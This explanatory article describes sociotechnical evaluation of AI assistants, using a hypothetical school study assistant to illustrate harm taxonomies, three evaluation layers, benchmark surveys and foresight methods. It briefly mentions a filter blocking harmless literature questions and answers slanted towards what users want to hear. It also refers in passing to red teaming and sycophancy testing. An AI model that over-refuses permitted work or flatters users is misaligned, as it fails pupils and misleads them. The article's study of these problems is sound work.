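# Sociotechnical evaluation of AI assistants before deployment

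## Language assistants, harm and sociotechnical systems

Sociotechnical evaluation of AI assistants means judging an assistant together with its users and the institutions where they use it, ideally before release. The practice borrows from machine learning, psychology, social science and safety engineering. It is based on the claim that whether an assistant harms anyone depends on who uses it, for what and in what setting, as well as on what the software can do.

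Many people now use such assistants. In its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, reports 1.2 billion weekly users. The number of separate people is probably lower. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* explains that a 2025 study by researchers at OpenAI and several universities counted logged-in users by account and everyone else by browser cookie, so one person with two accounts, or with a phone and a laptop, could count twice. Surveys avoid this problem. Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, based on nationally representative surveys in the United States, found that 60.8% of people aged 18 to 64 used generative AI in August 2026, and 40.5% of employed respondents used it for work. Generative AI is a somewhat wider category than assistants because it includes programs that only make images.

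### What counts as an AI assistant

An AI assistant is a system that users interact with in ordinary language, typed or spoken, and that answers, plans or acts on their behalf.

Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) use a stricter definition in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, a book-length study led from Google DeepMind. They define an assistant as an artificial agent with a natural-language interface whose function is to plan and carry out sequences of actions for a user, in one or more domains, in line with the user's expectations. By "agent" they mean a system that perceives its surroundings and acts on them towards a goal with some autonomy. In their example, an assistant books a restaurant by asking what food the user likes, checking the calendar, searching the web, presenting options and filling in the restaurant's form. A calculator, by contrast, runs the same fixed procedure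 every time. The assistant's autonomy is limited because the user sets the goal and the assistant works out only the steps. The user's expectations constrain those steps more tightly than the literal instruction does, so the assistant should check before carrying out a plan that would surprise the user.

A chatbot that only answers questions is a borderline case under this definition. The looser wording includes it, which is convenient because much of what can go wrong with an assistant can happen through its replies alone.

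Gabriel and colleagues made two further choices that matter for evaluation. They define an assistant by what its designers intend it to do, so an assistant that sends the wrong email is malfunctioning but still an assistant. They also keep moral terms out of the definition, so an assistant need not be good for its user to count as one. This leaves evaluators to investigate whether an assistant benefits its user, instead of settling the question by definition.

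### A study assistant at a school

A hypothetical secondary school offers its pupils, aged 14 to 18, an assistant for schoolwork. It explains steps in algebra, quizzes them on vocabulary, comments on drafts and helps them plan revision. Pupils can open it at any hour on a school laptop or their own phones, and it keeps notes from earlier conversations. Gabriel and colleagues would call this an "impersonal" assistant because it has no single owner and serves anyone who meets a condition, in this case being enrolled at the school. It can still tailor its replies to each pupil.

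Pupils also use the assistant in ways nobody planned. Some have it write their essays, and others tell it late in the evening about a falling-out with friends, panic before an exam, or trouble at home.

Several adults have a stake in what happens next. Teachers set and mark the homework. Parents have agreed to the scheme, perhaps without much idea of what their children will type. The school employs a counsellor. The developer is an outside company that will probably never meet a pupil, but it decides how the assistant behaves and what data it keeps.

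*Most tweens and teens use AI for schoolwork and emotional support* (Chatterjee, 2026), an article for the American public broadcaster NPR, reported survey data in which four out of five teenagers used chatbots for schoolwork and emotional support. Because that figure combines the two uses, it does not give the share of teenagers who bring their troubles to a chatbot. *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (Chatterjee, 2026) drew on data from Common Sense Media, an organisation that studies children's use of media. By the age of 13, nearly three-quarters of children have used a chatbot, and most say they turn to one for homework and when they feel stressed, lonely or anxious. A school that introduces a study assistant is therefore probably approving a habit its pupils already have, and that approval may change how much they trust the replies.

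### Model, system and product

People use "the AI" for at least three different objects, and an evaluator can test each of them separately.

The core of today's assistants is a large language model, a program that developers train on huge amounts of text to predict the next word. Given the words "Someone opened the", the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, with "door" well above "chair". A sampling rule picks one, and the process repeats. Gabriel and colleagues point out that this procedure alone doesn't make the model perform tasks for anybody, so developers have to adapt it. The simplest method is prompting, which puts written instructions before the user's message and leaves the model unchanged. Fine-tuning changes the model by training it further on examples of good conversations. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate sample replies, a second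 model (the reward model) learns to predict their ratings, and further training pushes the language model towards replies with high predicted ratings.

Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, use "AI system" to mean a model that is ready to go into a product, often after fine-tuning and sometimes with input and output filters. For an assistant, the system usually also includes tools, such as web search or a calculator, that let it fetch information and take actions, and memory that carries facts from one conversation to the next.

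The product is the system as people encounter it, including its screen or voice interface, its name, the age settings, the terms of use, and what the school told parents in its letter home.

Faults can enter at any of these points. Suppose the developer gives the study assistant's model a thousand exam questions and it answers nearly all of them correctly. This tests only the model. If the developer then adds a filter that blocks any message about suicide, a pupil writing about the suicides in *Romeo and Juliet* gets no help, even though the model could have provided it. Real filters make similar mistakes. Gabriel and colleagues note that a hate speech classifier may learn to associate mentions of a minority group with abuse, and then flag harmless sentences that name the group. Weidinger and colleagues add that filters against toxic language can remove disproportionately more content from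 some groups than from others.

The product itself also affects users. Gabriel and colleagues cite evidence that people are more likely to attribute human qualities to a machine when they speak to it than when they type. If that holds for teenagers, they could become more attached to the same system when speaking to it on a phone than when typing to it on a laptop. Exam questions would not reveal this difference.

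### Harm, hazard and risk

Harm is damage to someone. A pupil is harmed if they fall ill after following bad advice about a medicine, or if classmates see their private messages. A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm but may never do so. For example, the study assistant is available at two in the morning, when no adult is awake to notice a message about self-harm. This is a hazard every night of the school year, including the many nights when nothing happens.

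Risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. Usage varies here. Gabriel and colleagues reserve "risk" for the probability alone, which is tidy but awkward for anyone who has to decide what to fix first. Suppose that in a given week the study assistant has a 30% chance of giving some pupil a wrong date for a history test, and a one in ten thousand chance of missing a sign that a pupil is in danger. On probability alone the wrong date comes first by a factor of three thousand. Hardly anyone would accept that ranking. Engineers who list the ways a machine can fail generally score severity alongside likelihood; one established procedure, failure mode and effects analysis, also scores the chance of detecting the failure. The simplest formula multiplies the two main quantities:

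risk = probability of the harm × severity of the harm

Multiplying probability by severity looks more exact than it is. Probabilities share a scale, but harms as different as a lost mark and a death have no obvious common unit, so assigning severity scores requires a moral judgement.

An assistant can cause harm without malfunctioning. Gabriel and colleagues distinguish accidents, in which a system does something its designers did not intend, from misuse and from structural risks, in which the system does roughly what its designers wanted but the outcome is still bad. An assistant that is patient, warm and available every night may pose a structural risk to some pupils.

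Which risks are ethical ones? An outage on the evening before an exam is a nuisance. A risk becomes ethical, in the sense that matters for sociotechnical evaluation, when it bears on people's autonomy, fair treatment, wellbeing, privacy, access to the truth or share of the benefits. (Even the outage may qualify, if it falls mainly on pupils who have nobody at home to ask.)

Autonomy is a person's ability to form their own beliefs and make their own choices. Manipulation and relying on the assistant for every decision both threaten it. Wellbeing is harder to define, partly because what a user wants in the moment can differ from what is good for them over a year. Gabriel and colleagues warn designers against giving too much weight to immediate preferences. On privacy, they start from contextual integrity, the idea that information should move only in ways that suit the setting where someone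 disclosed it. For example, a pupil's remark about a parent's drinking is appropriate in the counsellor's office but not in a teacher's weekly usage report or the developer's training data.

Truthfulness covers both errors and answers slanted towards what users seem to want to hear. Fairness concerns whether the assistant serves different groups equally well. Gabriel and colleagues observe that developers have tested methods for making models less harmful mostly on English, so a pupil who writes in another language may be less well protected. The distribution of benefits is a broader concern because it includes people who never use the assistant.

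These values conflict in practice. If the study assistant alerts an adult whenever a pupil mentions self-harm, it may protect that pupil's wellbeing but reduce their privacy. Pupils who hear about the alerts may also stop mentioning self-harm.

### Sociotechnical systems

A sociotechnical system is a technology together with its users, the organisations around it and the rules they follow, studied as a whole. At the school, the system includes the assistant, pupils, teachers, parents, the counsellor, the developer and the policy on what counts as cheating.

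The idea of sociotechnical systems comes from research on British coal mining after the Second World War, when the Tavistock Institute in London studied why new machinery had disappointed its owners. In 1951 Eric Trist and Ken Bamforth described how the mechanised "longwall" method had broken up small teams that used to handle the whole job and had spread their tasks over separate shifts. Strain and absence followed, and output was lower than expected from the equipment. The machines were adequate, but the new method organised the men around them poorly, and the researchers concluded that managers should design the technology and the work together.

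Safety engineers reached a similar view. Weidinger and colleagues trace the older approach to industries that handled hazardous materials in tightly constrained processes, where engineers could check each component for possible failures and judge the whole plant by the combined results. This approach stops working when software and people interact freely. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in a 2012 book that safety is a property of the whole system, because an accident can arise from the interaction of parts that each work as specified.

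In 2019 Andrew Selbst and colleagues brought the argument to machine learning. They objected that computer scientists were defining fairness as a mathematical property of an algorithm's outputs, which leaves out the people who act on those outputs. For example, a score that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend can be balanced between groups and still lead to unequal treatment if judges follow it for some defendants and overrule it for others.

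Laura Weidinger and colleagues applied this way of thinking to language models in 2021, in a catalogue of risks ranging from offensive text to economic and environmental effects. Their 2023 paper turned it into a three-layer evaluation scheme covering the system's capability, its interaction with people, and its impact on wider systems. Both papers, like the study by Gabriel and colleagues, come largely from one laboratory and share several authors, so their agreement is weak evidence that the approach is right. The case for it has to rest on its arguments and on what other researchers have found.

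The study assistant shows the kinds of problems the three layers are meant to catch. At the capability layer, it gives a fluent but wrong explanation of why ice floats, and a pupil learns it. Evaluators could find this error with a set of test questions.

Harm to a person who uses an assistant may take months to develop. A lonely 15-year-old might talk to it every night, find it easier company than classmates, and gradually stop answering their messages, even though each of the assistant's replies, read on its own, is accurate and kind. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2026), a summary of the risks that Gabriel and colleagues discuss, lists this sort of emotional dependence under the relationship between user and assistant, and a decline in social connectedness under effects on society.

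At the institutional level, the head teacher notices that fewer pupils are visiting the counsellor, takes this as a sign that the assistant is meeting the need, and halves the counsellor's hours. The pupils who lose most may be those who never confided in the assistant and do not appear in its logs.

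## The argument that testing the model alone is not enough

A developer could put a million questions to the study assistant's model without learning that a head teacher would halve the counsellor's hours. Supporters of sociotechnical evaluation think such blind spots are common. Their argument has three premises:

1. Harm falls on people and institutions.
2. Whether an output harms anyone depends on who receives it, what they want it for, and the setting.
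3. Tests of the model alone hold those things fixed or leave them out.

They conclude that testing the model alone cannot show that an assistant is safe. Model tests can still be useful, and a single one can be enough to show that an assistant is unsafe.

Weidinger and colleagues give two reasons why testing the model alone is not enough. The first is that people experience harm outside the test, so a test score is only a proxy for it. The second is that harm can arise from interactions between parts, as Leveson argued, and inspecting the software alone would not reveal such harm. The first reason is weaker because some proxies are good, such as the thermometer readings doctors use to help detect infection. Its strength therefore depends largely on how well model scores track what happens to people. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), which presents a platform for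 measuring AI's effects on people, calls capability a poor proxy because models with comparable scores can behave differently and lead to different outcomes across users and settings. In some experiments with human participants, a model's behaviour has also poorly predicted its effect on people.

### Three layers of evaluation

Weidinger and colleagues' scheme sorts evaluations by what the evaluator examines.

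Capability evaluation examines the system and its parts, including the training data, the filters, the outputs and the electricity each answer uses. For the study assistant, evaluators might check whether its algebra explanations get worse when a pupil writes in Polish.

Human interaction evaluation examines whether the system works for the people using it, whether it works equally well for different groups, and what other effects it has on users. Evaluators might watch pupils revise with the assistant and then test them a month later without it. This layer also covers the workers whom developers pay to read and label harmful outputs.

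Systemic impact evaluation examines institutions, the economy, society and the natural environment. It can be quite local. In one of Weidinger and colleagues' examples, evaluators would find out how and in what circumstances pupils use assistants for homework, and who regards which uses as cheating. Some harms belong here because they are too small to detect except across a population.

Weidinger and colleagues reject any ordering of the three layers, whether by time or by importance. A researcher can study what earlier tutoring software did to schools before the developer has trained anything, and the developer will keep running capability tests for as long as it updates the model. *Position* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025), a paper on why people who label data disagree, does lay out the layers along the history of language technology, with capability testing in the early decades, human interaction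 from the 1990s and systemic impact since ChatGPT. On misinformation, Weidinger and colleagues themselves write that researchers can anticipate societal harms earlier but can measure them only after deployment, which is in some tension with their rejection of any order. Evaluators can therefore start work on all three layers at once, but direct measurements of harm to society will come late.

The layers also overlap. Red teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail, is normally a capability test, but if the evaluators also record how hard the testers had to work, they learn something about human interaction. Human interaction also affects capability, because the opinions of the people who rate a model's replies shape the next version of the model.

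### Misinformation, layer by layer

Weidinger and colleagues use misinformation as their worked example. At the capability layer, evaluators measure how often the system produces falsehoods. They can check its statements against Wikipedia or use a question set such as TruthfulQA, which covers topics that people often repeat false beliefs about. But a false output, such as a realistic video of a cat scuba diving, may not mislead anyone. Evaluators therefore also assess how believable an output is and whether it concerns a sensitive topic, such as an upcoming election.

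Believability depends on the audience, so measuring it requires studying human interaction. Evaluators show people true and false items, record which ones they accept, and measure whether their opinions shift afterwards. They also need to check whether people stop believing things that are true. Labels make this harder, because there is evidence that marking some items as fake makes people more inclined to believe the unmarked ones, which psychologists call the implied truth effect. A labelling feature could therefore leave readers worse informed even if it passed every technical check.

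At the systemic layer, researchers can track public trust in the news, or estimate how much of what people read is synthetic and false. They can also compare places with different levels of access to a system, as one group did with activity on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. None of these measurements isolates the effect of a single assistant very well, because trust in the news also falls for reasons unrelated to chatbots.

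The same falsehood can matter a great deal in one product and not at all in another. Suppose one model runs both a fiction-writing tool and a news tool, and in each it falsely writes that a town's main bridge has closed because engineers found cracks. This is fine for a novelist who asked for an invented event, but readers of the news tool take a longer route to work and the council has to issue denials. A test of factual accuracy would score both sentences the same. Weidinger and colleagues suggest running the same test for both products but setting different thresholds for an acceptable result.

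They add that the threshold should reflect how people really use the product, which is a serious complication for an assistant. A pupil might ask the study assistant for a short story set in the trenches of 1916, then copy an invented casualty figure from it into a history essay. No single threshold fits an assistant that the pupil uses for both fiction and reference within ten minutes.

### Errors of abstraction

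In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) attribute competent engineers' neglect of users to a habit that computer scientists learn in their first course, which is to treat a component as a box with inputs and outputs and ignore everything else. They describe five "traps" that follow from this habit. They were writing about fairness in tools such as the risk scores that judges use, but the traps apply to assistants as well.

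In the framing trap, engineers treat the software as the whole system when the property they care about belongs to a larger one. The main example is a risk score that judges follow only selectively. Its maker can promise a limit on racial disparity only by assuming that judges follow the score. The study assistant's developer could make a similar mistake by reporting that the assistant directs 99% of distressed pupils to the counsellor. That figure measures the assistant's advice, but a pupil gets help only if the counsellor has a free appointment.

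The portability trap is the assumption that a tool will work in a new setting because it worked in the old one. Selbst and colleagues take an example from the anthropologist Madeleine Akrich, who studied French-designed light bulbs and generators that failed in West Africa. The designers had not considered how villagers would share a generator or pay for the electricity. This error is especially likely with general-purpose assistants because developers build them for reuse. Results from testing an assistant on adults in offices may not hold for 14-year-olds at home.

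A new tool also changes how the people around it behave, and overlooking this is called the ripple effect trap. When two otherwise identical hospitals introduced CT scanners, radiologists and technicians used the machines in an existing struggle with each other. The head teacher's cut to the counsellor's hours is a similar effect. The developer could not have detected it by testing the assistant before it arrived, because the counsellor still worked a full week then.

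The formalism trap is letting a formula stand in for a contested idea such as fairness. People can make the same mistake with safety. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) warn in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* that halving a model's score for toxic language does not necessarily halve the harm it does. Finally, people who start from the technology may never ask whether they should build it, which is the solutionism trap. Perhaps the school should have paid the counsellor to work two more evenings a week, but a test score for the model gives no information about that alternative.

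de Troya, Kernahan and colleagues (2025), in *Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, moderate this criticism. Every organisation has to simplify, and a counsellor's referral note leaves things out too. The mistake is to omit something critical, so that the design fails once it returns to the place where people use it. They looked for such omissions in the tender documents for a job-matching system at the Dutch public employment service. The documents dealt with privacy and data security at length. They set no measure of how good the recommendations should be, gave jobseekers no way to complain, and did not mention anti-discrimination law. The researchers found all this by reading, without testing any model. They were predicting trouble, though, and did not observe the system in use.

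### Outputs that are wrong in any setting

The claim that harm depends on user, purpose and setting has exceptions. No purpose or audience makes it acceptable for a commercial image generator to produce sexual images of children. Other harms occur before the product has any users and do not involve its output. Training a model uses electricity, and labelling abusive text can distress the people who do it.

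So the premise is false if it covers every harm. The conclusion still follows from the weaker premise that many serious harms depend on context, because these exceptions help only with showing that a system is *unsafe*. If a tester obtains one such image, the developer knows without a user study that the system is unacceptable. If the tester tries ten thousand times and obtains none, the developer has learned about only that kind of harm and still doesn't know whether pupils are becoming dependent on the assistant.

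Even when testing the model could be enough, the public often cannot see the results. *Position* (2026), a paper on preventing AI-generated child abuse material, includes an audit of the public documentation for 14 widely used image and video generators. Among those with a model card or system card (a document where the developer describes a system and its testing), only OpenAI's Sora models had sections dedicated to child safety. Several popular generators, including Midjourney and Grok Imagine, had no public card at all. The developers may have safeguards they have not described.

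A harder objection is that some harms require an ability the model may lack. An assistant that can only write text, for example, cannot fake a photograph. For these harms, testing the model alone comes close to showing safety, so the argument needs an exception, though a narrow one in practice. Weidinger and colleagues point out that developers do not fully know what their own models can do, so failing to find an ability is weak evidence that it is absent. Other harms require very little ability. In the 1960s, some people confided in Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA even though it did little more than turn their statements back into questions.

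### The case for model tests

Model tests have practical advantages that are missing from studies of people, such as one that follows pupils for a year. Once developers have built an automated test, they can run it every night at modest cost and compare one model with another. The result should be the same each time unless someone has changed the model. Developers can also act on what they find by retraining the model, whereas they have no influence over a pupil's home life.

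These are good reasons to test models early and often, and Weidinger and colleagues accept them. They treat capability results as early indicators of harm. If the study assistant performs worse in Polish, Polish-speaking pupils are likely to bear more of any resulting harm. But a convenient test may not be informative, so someone has to check the indicator against the harm itself, and developers rarely wait for that before announcing a release. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) describes how major laboratories present scores on safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) as signs of progress. Many of those scores rise simply because models become more capable in general, and critics call presenting them as safety progress "safetywashing".

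Could evaluators put the missing context back into the score? Yu and colleagues propose a correction that does part of the job:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests of that kind

Suppose the study assistant refuses 98% of harmful requests in each of two categories. One category makes up 1 in 1,000 of the pupils' messages and the other 1 in 50,000. Across all messages, the assistant gives a harmful answer in the common category once every 50,000 messages (0.02 × 0.001) and in the rare category once every 2.5 million. Pupils therefore get one kind of harmful answer fifty times as often as the other, even though the refusal rates are the same.

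That is an improvement, but it has limits. An unreleased assistant has no message logs, so its developer must take the shares from another product. The formula also estimates only how often people encounter an answer, not how it affects them. For messages about self-harm, the estimate may even be misleading, because a flat refusal could be the worst reply a frightened pupil can get.

Testers can also describe a setting in the prompt, such as that the user is 15, that it is two in the morning and that nobody else is awake. The premise that model tests leave out context is therefore too strong, since evaluators can vary the *described* context as much as they like. But they cannot write in how a real pupil will respond, that night or over the next six months. According to *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, several widely reported cases of harm developed over many exchanges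 and could not have come from any single reply. Simulated users are one attempt to fill this gap. Similarly, certain faults in AI agents, such as reliance on outdated information, may appear only in real use, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

### How much context is enough?

Once evaluators consider the context in which an assistant is used, they have to decide how much of it to study, which is hard because nobody can study all of it. For example, a pupil's reaction to the assistant depends on their friends, the friends' behaviour depends partly on the school, and the school depends on its budget.

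Selbst and colleagues concede that including everything would throw away the benefits of abstraction. They recommend drawing the boundary around at least one technical element and one social element, and stating what it contains. At the school, the claim might be that the assistant refers distressed pupils to an adult and that an adult reads each referral by the next morning. An evaluator can test that claim, and a second school can easily tell whether it has an adult to do this.

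Someone still has to choose which social element to include. de Troya and colleagues argue that people negotiate what counts as relevant context, and that the answer depends on who is deciding. A counsellor would probably include the referral process, which a developer might never think of. No general rule settles the choice, so this objection is still partly valid. But it also applies to tests of the model alone, because leaving out everything social is also a decision about what to include.

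General-purpose assistants raise another form of this difficulty, because nobody has a complete list of their uses. Weidinger and colleagues suggest evaluating hypothetical uses, starting with the riskiest, and then monitoring what people actually do. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) instead limits its survey to what developers can assess without knowing the use, partly because companies that build general models often know little about the settings where customers will deploy them. This is a reasonable division of labour, but it does not show that any particular product is safe. Developers also still have to guess at uses, because writing a set of test prompts means imagining some uses and leaving out others.

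### What surveys of evaluation have found

Weidinger and colleagues tried to find out how far evaluation extends beyond the model in practice. They collected every safety evaluation of generative AI systems they knew of, up to 10 October 2023, and sorted them by type of harm, layer and kind of output.

Coverage was sparse and uneven. The collection included 83 evaluations of representation harms, such as stereotyping, but 17% of these covered binary gender and occupation, for example by checking whether a model assumes that a nurse is a woman. Age, religion, disability and social class received much less attention. Of all the evaluations collected, 75% tested text, four tested audio and none tested video. Most examined capabilities, and few looked at human interaction or systemic impact. Because the collection depended on what one group of researchers and their reviewers knew about, the exact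 percentages matter less than the general pattern.

Later surveys show that testing of models has grown in volume and variety. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reviewed the documents that accompanied leading models in late 2025. OpenAI's documents for GPT-5 covered deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and red teaming by outside organisations. Anthropic's documents for Claude 4.5 covered the risks of letting the model act as an agent. Across 100 model cards, however, technical categories appeared more than 90% of the time, while safety-critical categories often appeared less than half the time.

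The number of safety tests has grown, but their scope has not broadened. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% looked only for risks their makers had defined in advance, and 79% relied mainly on pass or fail rates, which count a trivial failure as much as a grave one. Only 36 benchmarks distinguished levels of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their levels. Thirty-four percent stated which risks they did not cover. This may be the most worrying finding for a school, which could easily mistake a good score for a general assurance of safety.

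Reuel and colleagues looked instead at reporting, reading 186 reports that developers issued when releasing models and 248 later sources, mostly from independent researchers. They scored each from 0 (no mention) to 3 (a full account) on seven subjects, including bias, privacy, environmental cost and the working conditions of people who label data. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and independent evaluations 2.64. Part of that gap probably comes from the method, because the researchers searched for independent studies subject by subject, and a paper about bias will naturally describe its bias tests in detail.

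Developers' own reporting on environmental cost fell from an average of 2.0 for models released in the second quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for those released in the third quarter of 2025. Bias reporting also declined over the years but recovered from 0.32 to 1.09 in that last quarter. Only 11 models came out in that quarter, so the recovery may not last. Interviews with developers suggest that difficulty only partly explains the decline. One developer said that in the current political climate bias is "something we downplay". The same developer said companies often run these evaluations only if they help sell the product, affect business figures or satisfy a regulator.

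These later surveys cannot show whether studies of users and institutions now make up a larger share of safety work. None of them repeats the 2023 count by layer, Reuel and colleagues deliberately left out effects on people and society, and a review of benchmarks will mostly find model tests. There are new methods for studying users. For example, *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes measuring which malicious tasks a person and an AI system can accomplish together, instead of scoring the system's answers alone. But in October 2026, *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* still listed the failure to capture behaviour over sustained interactions among the main gaps in current practice.

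## Foreseeing harms before an assistant has users

While the study assistant is still a plan, it is easy to change. The developer can leave out the memory feature, and the school can decide to switch the assistant off at ten every night. But nobody knows yet whether either change is worth making. Two years later, the school may have good evidence that late-night conversations harm some pupils. By then the assistant is harder to change, because teachers have planned homework around it, pupils expect it to remember them, and the contract has three years left.

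Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but know too little about its effects to say what needs changing. Once the effects are plain, change has become slow and expensive. David Collingridge described this problem, now called Collingridge's dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Gabriel and colleagues conclude that developers have to anticipate harm, because anyone who waits for certainty will probably act too late. Collingridge doubted forecasts and advised keeping technologies easy to correct. A school adopting an assistant, for example, can follow both pieces of advice by thinking ahead about harms and signing a one-year contract.

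Foresight produces a reasoned list of whom an assistant could harm, how, and under what conditions. For the school, a useful entry would be that a pupil who mentions self-harm on a Friday night may get no help from an adult before Monday if the assistant only passes on the counsellor's office hours. "The assistant may affect wellbeing" is useless because nobody could test it or prevent it. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) describes a tool whose instructions to a language model make the same distinction. Their example of a bad entry is "Creates bias in the system", and their example of a good one is misclassifying CVs with non-English names as lower quality.

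Evaluators can use a list like this to decide what to measure and to start a structured hazard analysis, but it doesn't show how often a harm will happen.

### Harm taxonomies

The quickest way to start identifying possible harms is to use an existing list. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), the first catalogue from Laura Weidinger's group, draws on computer science, linguistics and the social sciences to describe 21 risks in six areas. Some were already established when it appeared, and others were predictions. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database that combines many such lists, reproduces a later version of the catalogue that labels stereotyping, offensive language and poorer performance in some languages as "Observed". A taxonomy is therefore partly a record of known harms, which shouldn't be counted as successful predictions.

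In 2023 Weidinger and colleagues revised the six areas. Applied to the school, each area yields at least one entry:

| Harm area | A possible entry for the study assistant |
|---|---|
| Representation and toxicity | It marks down drafts that contain a regional dialect |
| Misinformation | A pupil with a headache follows wrong advice about how many tablets to take |
| Information and safety | One pupil's private notes appear in another pupil's conversation |
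| Malicious use | A pupil has it write cruel messages in the style of a classmate's friend |
| Human autonomy and integrity | A lonely pupil comes to depend on it and withdraws from friends |
| Socioeconomic and environmental | Pupils with no quiet place to use it at home fall behind |

The fifth area shows how such lists develop. The 2021 catalogue had an area for harms of human-computer interaction, and a central concern there was that people who thought of a program as human would trust it too much. The 2023 version puts over-reliance under human autonomy and explicitly includes emotional dependence.

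A taxonomy's strength is its breadth. Engineers who think mainly about wrong answers also have to consider "malicious use", such as by a bully. But the taxonomy names only general categories of harm and gives little help in identifying the specific harms in each. Whether the dialect entry is a real danger, for example, depends on facts about the school that no general list contains.

### Speculative ethics and user journeys

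Gabriel and colleagues call their method "sociotechnical speculative ethics". It is speculative because it deals with technology that may not exist yet, so it requires imagination. It also has to start from the best evidence about the present.

Gabriel and colleagues, for example, reason about how users could come to depend on an assistant. Assistants use fluent language, imitate human cues and have access to personal information, so people may conclude that an assistant has feelings or cares about them, and become attached. Attachment can make it hard for them to stop using the assistant even if they want to. Separately, a person who has handed over enough tasks may find stopping too disruptive, which Gabriel and colleagues call material dependence. In both cases, the company could harm the user further by withdrawing the product.

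A chain of plausible steps can still be improbable. If each of four steps has a 70% chance of happening given the earlier ones, the whole chain has about a 24% chance (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). Readers tend to find a story more convincing as it gets longer and more detailed, although each added step makes it less likely.

For a more concrete approach, Gabriel and colleagues suggest mapping "critical user journeys", a technique from product design. The evaluator writes down the steps a person might take when using the product for some purpose, including purposes nobody intended. One of their examples is a person who becomes emotionally attached to an assistant built for office tasks. As with other hypothetical uses, they would start with the riskiest journeys, such as those involving medical or legal advice.

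One journey at the school might go like this:

1. At 10.40 on a Friday night, a 16-year-old asks for help with probability homework.
2. She types that she can't concentrate because her parents are shouting.
3. The assistant replies kindly and asks whether she wants to talk about it.
4. They exchange messages until after midnight. The assistant gives her the counsellor's hours, which begin again on Monday.
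5. It saves a note about trouble at home.
6. On Monday she opens her laptop in class, next to a friend, and the assistant asks how things are with her parents.

The journey and the taxonomy reveal different problems. The taxonomy's entry about private notes concerns a leak between accounts, which an engineer would look for in the database. In the journey, the notes stay in the right account and no component fails, but the friend reads them off the screen. The journey also reveals the gap over the weekend and shows that the conversation began as homework, so she would never have seen a warning on a separate "wellbeing" page.

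But the journey follows one user, so it can't show how pupils who never open the assistant lose out when the head teacher cuts the counsellor's hours. It also leaves out dialect and who has a quiet room at home. The taxonomy at least has a row where someone might write these down. If the school had time for only one method, the journey would probably identify more problems it could fix before the first day of term. The taxonomy's breadth is more useful to the developer, which sells to many schools.

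### Scenarios written by the public

In both of those methods, a professional does the imagining. For *My Future with My Chatbot*, Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos (2024) asked members of the public instead. They recruited 135 people in the United States through an online panel, explained what chatbots could and couldn't do, and asked each person to write a short, believable story of at least 1,000 characters about how a personal chatbot affects somebody's life, whether the impact was good or bad. The writers then explained why the impact mattered to them. The researchers removed 15 off-topic stories. They also ran all the stories through a detector of machine-written text and contacted 16 people whose stories it had flagged. Of those, 14 withdrew, which left 106 stories.

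Stories could contain several kinds of impact:

| | Good | Bad |
|---|---|---|
| For individuals | 47 stories | 40 stories |
| For society | 5 stories | 26 stories |

People mostly expected chatbots to be useful to them personally, and hardly anyone expected society to gain. The bad outcomes for individuals included lost creativity and critical thinking, isolation, and less contact with other people. Most of them worried about what relying on a working chatbot would do to people, rather than about the chatbot malfunctioning.

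Kieslich and colleagues also consider impacts that only one or two people mention. One writer described chatbots weakening religion, and another thought they could help people with attention disorders get through the day. Rare answers like these are a good reason to ask many people, but they are hard to act on because a single story doesn't show whether the writer has noticed something real. Kieslich and colleagues present the method as a guide to where to look first, and accept that some scenarios may be unrealistic.

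The study is of limited use to the school because everyone in the sample spoke fluent English and used an online panel, and only six stories dealt with education. White participants wrote about bad impacts more often than others did (59% against 44%), but the researchers warn that the sample was too small for firm conclusions about group differences. The school would do better to ask its own pupils for stories, because 15-year-olds know things about group chats and shared laptops that neither the developer nor a panel of American adults is likely to think of.

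*Particip-AI* (2024), another framework for collecting the public's expectations, also asks people what would happen if an application were not built, a question that risk lists tend to leave out. People's answers helped predict whether they thought developers should go ahead. Without the study assistant, the school's pupils would use whatever chatbot is already on their phones, so a list of the assistant's harms needs to include a comparison with that alternative.

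### Tools that suggest harms

Collecting stories from a hundred people takes time and money, so researchers have tried using language models for some of the work. An early tool, AHA!, combines the ways a system can go wrong with the people it affects, and turns each combination into a vignette. Crowd workers and a language model then complete the vignette with a possible harm. At the school, one vignette might concern a false alert about self-harm, which could expose a pupil who had only been writing about a novel. Another might concern an alert that fails to fire, which could leave a pupil in danger without help.

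A model asked to predict harms without guidance tends to repeat a few kinds and miss others. In *Simulating Policy Impacts*, Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2024) asked GPT-4, an OpenAI model, for ten scenarios about how generative AI in the media could affect people's wellbeing. Nine involved mental harm, two involved addiction, two involved damage to reputation, and none involved physical harm. Coverage improved only when the researchers supplied 50 specific kinds of impact, drawn from earlier scenarios by human writers. The model was good at elaborating on a list of impacts but poor at producing the list itself. This omission would be serious for the school, which most needs to prevent physical harm to pupils.

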